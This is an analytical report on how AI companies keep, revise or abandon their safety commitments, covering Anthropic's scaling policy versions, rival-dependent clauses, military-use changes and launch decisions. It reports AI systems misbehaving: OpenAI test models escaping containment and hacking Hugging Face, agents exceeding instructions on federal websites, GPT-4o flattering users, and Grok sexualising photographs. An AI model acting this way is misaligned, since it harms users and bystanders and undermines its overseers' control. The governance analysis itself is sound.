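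The objection explains little of Mistral's own results. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. In the transparency index, the five developers with open models outscored the eight with closed ones in every part of the index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) counted Mistral among the eight because it scored the company on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights had not been released.

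### Where the assessments agree

The table brings together the results for companies that appear in at least two of the four assessments and illustrate the pattern best.

| Company | White House promises it showed it had kept | Score for its safety framework | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Place in the 2025 transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | Middle |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | Middle |
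| Google | 77% | 20% | C | Middle |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Middle |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | Middle |
| IBM | 53% | Not scored | Not graded | Top |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | Bottom |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | Bottom |

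Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three safety assessments, while xAI and Mistral do badly in every assessment that includes them. The eight companies with both a White House score and a framework score rank similarly on the two, with a correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Transparency is the exception, with IBM far ahead of the companies that lead on safety.

The assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. All four teams also read documents written by the developers, and large developers have more staff to write them.

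The teams agree more convincingly on which promises companies neglect. Companies have done least on the commitments that would let other people check whether they keep the rest. Every White House signatory reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Most frameworks don't mention internal auditors, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found too few genuinely independent audits.

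## How companies rewrite their commitments

The audits measured companies against the promises in force at the time, but companies can change those promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest case to follow because the company publishes every version with a log of changes. By December 2026 there were nine versions, and Anthropic still listed the one from 8 July as current.

### Five ways to weaken a promise

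A company can weaken a promise in at least five ways without breaking it, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an example of each.

| Method | Anthropic's wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a threshold undefined | It cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the deciding tests | Anthropic judges later whether it has crossed the line |
| Add "as appropriate" | Tests "by external parties as appropriate" | Anthropic decides when outsiders test a model |
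| Keep the right to revise | The policy is a "living document" | Any promise can change before it applies |
| Make a duty depend on rivals | It will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | The duty ends when a rival catches up |
| Turn a duty into a goal | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Missing the target breaks no promise |

All five can be reasonable. If Anthropic could not revise its policy, for instance, it would still be following its guesses from 2023. The important question is who controls the revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

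### The pause commitment, 2023–2025

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the pause but made the exception much broader. If another developer was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The exception now covered ordinary commercial rivals as well as rogue states, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before using the exception.

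The same version made the tests less specific. Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance and required its staff to make a case that a model was well short of each threshold. It also raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to test more often but less well. SaferAI (2024), in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards*, objected that vaguer thresholds and safeguards would make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments. Both sides have a point, since a fixed test can become useless within a year, but outsiders can see whether a company passed it.

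Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, shortly before Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards on 22 May:

- On 31 March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. It said that capabilities did not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.
- On 14 May, it narrowed the Level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

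Anthropic made the second change because, it said, Level 3 mainly concerned large numbers of people using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. It argued that these people were more likely to jailbreak the model than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it announced that it was applying the standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the old version.

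### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It divided safeguards into those it planned to adopt regardless of what its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The effect depended on the type of danger. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its Level 3 protections. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommended that every frontier developer make a strong case that even the most capable states could not steal or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself planned to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development,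 and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Carrying out this plan would not guarantee that it could make the case it recommended.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals with target dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported reaching that goal on 6 October 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is modest evidence that a non-binding goal can motivate a company, although Anthropic judged the result itself and had chosen a target it thought it could reach.

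Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it considers its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The report covers some models that the public cannot use, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details.

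These reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. They do not replace the pause, because a report can conclude that a model is dangerous and that Anthropic should continue anyway.

### Later versions

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times in the following five months. The table shows the main changes, taken from version 3.1 (April 2026) and version 3.4 (July 2026).

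| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | A new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | A narrower threshold for AI research, and fewer staff with guaranteed access to complete Risk Reports |

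None of them restored the pause commitment. "Strongly consider" requires some thought but no particular decision. The changes in version 3.2 are more substantial because they give another body power over who checks the company.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify because it makes one part of the threshold harder to meet and another part easier. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team develop weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise need, but the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

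In July, Anthropic slightly loosened its commitment to share Risk Reports with staff. It had promised complete reports to all staff who had regular security clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly edited ones to the rest. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some of the information was extremely sensitive.

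The threshold for AI research changed more. Under version 3.1, a company-wide speed-up counted if AI had doubled the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without it. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. For example, if progress without AI would be ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. If the fastest earlier period was twelvefold a year, the new threshold would be 144-fold.

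Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture AI progress feeding on itself. If AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace might stay constant. The reasoning makes sense, but the timing was awkward. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the revision, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

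On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, so if it had narrowed the threshold to avoid ever meeting it, the attempt failed. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It thought, but was not certain, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot properly assess the decision, because some of the forecasts behind it are secret.

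Under the old policy, this could have forced a pause. Version 2.2 required much stronger security at a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold might not have applied yet, since the November decision rested partly on models that Anthropic had not built. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers the research, record-keeping and reviewed reports in Anthropic's plan, but not an automatic pause.

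Later that month, Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary. With the duty to pause removed, Anthropic could decide for itself whether to delay the model and for how long.

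### Dishonesty, learning or competition

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not provide strong enough evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

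The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later worked on version 3.0 at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. In his account, a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and create agreement about risks.

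Karnofsky also thought the old rules were distorting Anthropic's work. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company for years, staff would be under pressure to find that it had not. Reports could be more honest if they carried no automatic penalty. He preferred ambitious but achievable targets, and gave jailbreak protection as an example. To meet the old Level 3 standard, departments with different priorities had to cooperate on filters, customer exemptions and rules for partners, and he doubted they would have done so otherwise.

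Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy very differently. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that such accounts probably had some truth to them but said he had seen few specific examples. He also wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what others did.

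That impression was reasonable. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also describe the first version as committing Anthropic to pause. That version's exception was for an extreme emergency, which a reader would not have taken to include ordinary competition.

The evidence for deliberate deception is nonetheless weak. Anthropic published its exceptions, logged its changes and announced the end of the pause commitment. A company planning to deceive could have kept the written promise and declared each new model to be just below the threshold. A more convincing charge is that Anthropic benefited from a reputation for having bound itself, and did too little to correct people who believed it had. It had a good opportunity to correct them in October 2024, when it broadened the exception but still described its commitment to adequate safeguards as unchanged.

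What Anthropic learned explains many of the other changes. It could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its thresholds would prove. It also added new duties, such as outside review, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted more freedom. But that ambiguity does not explain why it dropped its commitment to pause, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could respond by pausing earlier.

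Competition explains that decision better, and Anthropic largely said so. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem", in which careful developers pause and the least careful set the pace. Karnofsky was more specific, saying that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something with a similar effect, and he expected some rivals to treat such a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic therefore removed the promise when it began to look as if keeping it might mean pausing while rivals moved ahead.

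Karnofsky would reply that a promise is not worth keeping if doing so makes the world more dangerous. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone might make it look alarmist and help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out a later pause, but doubted that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance. The critics' best answer is that a company's caution has to be judged by what it does. If a careful developer always moves as fast as a careless one, customers and governments gain much less from having it in the lead.

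Williams and Freund of GovAI welcomed one of the new clauses about competitors but feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises. However, two of Anthropic's main rivals had already made some of their safeguards depend on competitors.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

In version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that it might adopt them only if others did the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later. Google DeepMind's next version, in September 2025, became stricter in two respects, adding new risks and extending safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

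OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

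Meta has no need of a separate clause for this, because its thresholds already depend on whether rivals' models offer the same dangerous ability.

Anthropic's version 3.0 has three clauses about competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay if necessary.
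- If one competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

There is no duty to delay in the most worrying case, where a close rival has weak safeguards. The second clause is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

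The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses also work differently when information about rivals is missing. OpenAI keeps its normal requirements unless it confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic takes on the duty in its second clause only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Karnofsky acknowledges that companies find it very hard to learn about each other's safeguards, so this information will usually be missing. When it is, OpenAI's clause is the safer of the two.

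Either kind of clause can spread one company's carelessness to the others. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second lowers its requirements in response, and a third could then cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, but OpenAI could still end up well below its original standard.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little if only one company adopts it. If thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, expensive security at one developer will not keep the capability from them. The argument is much weaker for safeguards against a company losing control of its own model, because a rival's poor safeguards don't make that model safer.

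The Future of Life Institute's panel, which faulted all four of these companies over their pause commitments, criticised a "moving goalpost" in safety frameworks. That is a fair description of the overall direction, but OpenAI later tightened its rules. It twice paused some of its training, the second time after a research model gained limited internet access, and in autumn 2026 it introduced the stricter rules set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). It now runs frontier training without live internet access, requires evidence-based arguments for safety, and reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. A company can evidently tighten its rules under heavy competition when the danger appears inside its own systems.

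### Military use

Companies have also loosened their rules on military use, usually by deleting a ban or adding an exception.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses but still barred using its models to develop weapons or harm people | Clearer rules, and some national security work fitted its mission |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed exceptions for selected government agencies, such as for analysing foreign intelligence | To enable "beneficial uses" by those agencies |
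| November 2024 | Meta | Let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, despite a general ban on "military" and "warfare" uses | To support the security of the United States and its allies |
| February 2025 | Google | Deleted a list of uses it would not pursue, including "weapons" | "Global competition" for AI leadership, which it thought democracies should win |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems for "all lawful purposes", with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The US military needed strong AI because its adversaries were adopting it |

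These changes differ in size. Anthropic kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance when it added its exceptions. OpenAI's old wording had ruled out even defensive work, such as helping the military protect its software. Google gave up the most, because its list had been a public promise about what it would never build. It had adopted the list in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Seven years later, Google could delete the list without those employees' consent.

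Changing political views explain more here than learning does, since companies did not discover between 2018 and 2025 that weapons were less harmful than they had thought. Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many people in the technology industry that democracies needed better weapons, and a person can hold that view without any commercial motive. But the companies also had money at stake. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

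Google and OpenAI also justified their changes by citing competition between countries, which is a different kind of competition from the one in the safety frameworks. Competition between countries does not require every American company to supply the military. Competition between companies adds a separate pressure, because if one developer refuses a contract, a competitor may take it. OpenAI reached its 2026 agreement just as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over similar limits reached a critical point.

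## How launch and sales decisions test stated norms

A company that publishes a norm still has to apply it when a product is nearly ready or a customer is waiting. Managers must then decide whether to delay a launch because a tester has doubts, or whether to lose a contract to keep a promise. They mostly decide in private, but interviews with staff, leaked documents and companies' own accounts reveal a good deal about how they do it.

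### Who decides on a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of the models in ChatGPT at the time:

1. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with the model's personality.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved well, which they called "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm that a malicious user could cause.
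4. If the model might be a frontier model, staff also tested it for dangers such as helping to create biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company attacked it.
5. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one (an A/B test).

A bad result on OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch. The company also tested for problems such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

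Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards against severe risks. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can therefore object to a launch but can't stop one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the group. The institute also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of executives.

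One argument for giving executives the final say on a launch is that they answer for the whole company, while an adviser who would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay may object too readily. However, executives may be too quick to approve a launch, because they are also responsible for revenue and often set the launch date.

### What happens to objections

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Few of them met open hostility. Sam (a pseudonym) said colleagues were not antagonistic but felt "pressure to get this thing out".

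Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time available before each launch. Ethics staff often had neither the authority to require changes nor the budget to pay for them, so they had to persuade product teams to spend their own time and money. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when fixing a problem could mean missing the launch date.

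Performance targets made it harder to persuade companies to change. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company had no reason to change. Engineers also asked ethics staff for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, though neither the law nor research supplied one.

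Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships on which ethics staff relied. James had three bosses in three months.

Objections were more effective when staff raised them early, while a team was still designing the product. Finding an influential ally on the team also helped, as did offering automated tools that took little effort to use. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead. That approach works well for problems like a face detector that misses some customers, but badly when the team shouldn't use AI for a feature at all, a situation several interviewees had encountered.

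Objecting could also be personally risky. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The 25 who agreed may not be typical, but the same complaint is common in other research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, more than 120 of which reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and staff at start-ups found it even harder to get support.

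The review also found progress. In the early studies, testing a model for fairness usually depended on a motivated individual, and some assessments began as conversations at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs and established test procedures, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Companies have become better at finding problems, but they may still be unwilling to delay a product to fix them.

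Staff told researchers that leaders were easier to convince when the work took little effort, protected the company's reputation, met a customer's request or helped it comply with a law. Some of the studies warn that arguments based on profit encourage companies to adopt only the ethical practices that suit their business.

This evidence is more useful for explaining how objections fail than for estimating how often they do. The figure of 120 is a number of studies, not launches, and it includes studies that also describe successes. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though that would give them more reason to play down the problem than to exaggerate it.

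### Launches that went ahead

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The following April, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to assess OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made testing faster, which is probably true of some tests, and a shorter test is not always worse. But automation is unlikely to help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test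 for.

Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discouraged this. The company thinks several changes together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learned to agree more.

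Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* argues from the company's account that it released the update prematurely.

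OpenAI's account gives no sign that a deadline or a rival forced the decision, and the warning was vague enough that a careful manager might have missed its importance. The more serious mistake was to base the decision on the A/B test, which measured whether people liked the model, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. James had faced a similar problem, when a measure of what users wanted outweighed a concern that had no numbers to support it.

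In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document whose rules had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which makes this case harder to explain as an oversight. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples permitting these conversations were mistaken, contradicted its policies and had been removed after Reuters asked about them. Since the people responsible for objecting had apparently approved the rules, a stronger right to object would not have helped unless they had used it.

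In early January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images, and Grok often did. Some of the pictures were of children. X said that it removed illegal material and that users who made it would face consequences. It then limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse it, but subscribers still could. X announced only after regulators in several countries had intervened that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

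Other disputes concern what a company's safety framework requires. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three launches that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, considers violations or evasions:

- **xAI, August 2025.** The company's new framework barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming.
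- **OpenAI, February 2026.** GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the missing safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.
- **Google, February 2026.** An improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, then that it had carried out additional ones. It published a model card a week later, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

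xAI's is the clearest failure, because the company had set a number in advance and its model missed it by a wide margin. OpenAI's defence would be stronger if it could reliably measure how long a model can work alone, but it admitted that it had no robust way to do so. Google may well have done enough testing, and its offence may have been to publish late. In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule meant.

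### Decisions that cost something

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million by keeping to its limits on military use. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

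After Anthropic sued, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon designation while it considered the case.

The refusal did not end criticism of Anthropic's military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When journalists pressed Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said such use would not break Anthropic's rules, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic evidently gave up a lot to defend two limits, but they still allow a great deal, and the company may be unable to find out whether a customer respects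 them.

In April, Anthropic chose to forgo general sales of its Mythos model. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to help them improve their defences. A week later, OpenAI introduced its own cybersecurity model. It argued that existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of current models, according to *In the Wake of Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model*.

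In June Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. Although Anthropic had been more cautious than OpenAI in April, its June release was not cautious enough for the government.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a separate model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

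OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. When the company published the post on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

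OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

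OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents had copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The company said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

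These pauses are good evidence that a safety framework can restrain a company, at least for a while. In July the Future of Life Institute observed that the leading companies supported a slowdown only if their rivals agreed to stop at the same time. A few weeks later, OpenAI stopped some of its work without such an agreement. But the first pause was short and followed a serious accident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that month, so the next model to reach "critical" may face different rules. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, The Next Web doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure.

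The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights, after which it could neither monitor users nor withdraw the model, so it had to act during training. But the safeguard is modest. The new model is still far better at hacking than the previous version, which scored 33%, and people who download it can try to teach it what Moonshot left out.

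### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main cases. The entries on commercial benefit are plausible gains, not proof of anyone's motive.

| Decision | Cost of restraint | How the public found out | Legal exposure | Commercial benefit of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm gave way** | | | | |
| OpenAI shortened its testing | Later launches | Journalists | Low, since no US law set a minimum | Little that customers could see |
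| OpenAI released the GPT-4o update | Keeping the old version for longer | Users noticed | Unclear at the time | Little that customers could see |
| Meta allowed sensual chats with children | Probably small | Journalists | High | Trust of parents |
| xAI let Grok sexualise photographs | Limiting a popular feature | Users and journalists | High | Trust of advertisers |
| **Company accepted a cost** | | | | |
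| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Up to $200 million, plus other government business | Public dispute | Increased by the refusal | Reputation with staff and other customers |
| Anthropic restricted Mythos | Lost general sales | Company announcement | Possible claims from victims of hacking | Publicity and ties with large partners |
| OpenAI paused training | Delays and more computing | Company announcement | High after the break-ins | Reassured investors |
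| Moonshot removed hacking material | 9.5 points on one test | Company announcement | Unclear | Reputation for care |

Cost does not distinguish the companies that kept to their norms from those that didn't. OpenAI could have kept the old GPT-4o for another month at little expense, while Anthropic's refusal put far more than one contract at risk. Legal exposure does not distinguish them either, because Meta and xAI had a lot to lose in court and went ahead anyway. They may have underestimated the legal risk or thought nobody would find out.

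The decisions differ much more in how public they were. The companies announced three of the four costly ones themselves, and the fourth became a public fight. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update because a few testers felt uneasy, hardly anyone would have known. Companies probably find restraint hardest to maintain when they get no credit for it, as is the case in most everyday launch decisions.

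Restraint can also be good for business. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to sell shares, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic used OpenAI's first pause to promote its own approach, claiming that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. That was a bold claim, since Anthropic had recently found that its own models had broken into real systems during testing.

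Restricting Mythos makes people who might otherwise have been hacked safer, whether Anthropic did it out of conscience or for publicity. But a commercial benefit makes the restraint less dependable, because the company may stop when the benefit disappears. The Pentagon case is the hardest to explain by commercial interest, since Anthropic held to its position after the government began to punish it.

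Who is harmed seems to matter too. Mythos, Astra and Kimi all raised the risk of cyberattacks, which can hit AI companies, their largest customers and governments. The harm from GPT-4o's flattery, Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's images fell mainly on individual users and strangers. This difference resembles the record of Responsible Care, which seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Eight cases can't establish the same pattern for AI, but it is worth testing.

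These cases also cannot show how often companies keep their norms. The table has four on each side because the comparison needed a similar number of each. Journalists and users tend to discover failures that cause visible harm, and companies tend to announce their sacrifices. Neither source covers ordinary decisions, such as a tester getting two more days of testing or a manager quietly ignoring a warning.

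OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and one became notorious. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from this, because they don't know whether testers also objected to the other four or how many updates OpenAI abandoned. They would need a record of every serious objection and what the company did about it.

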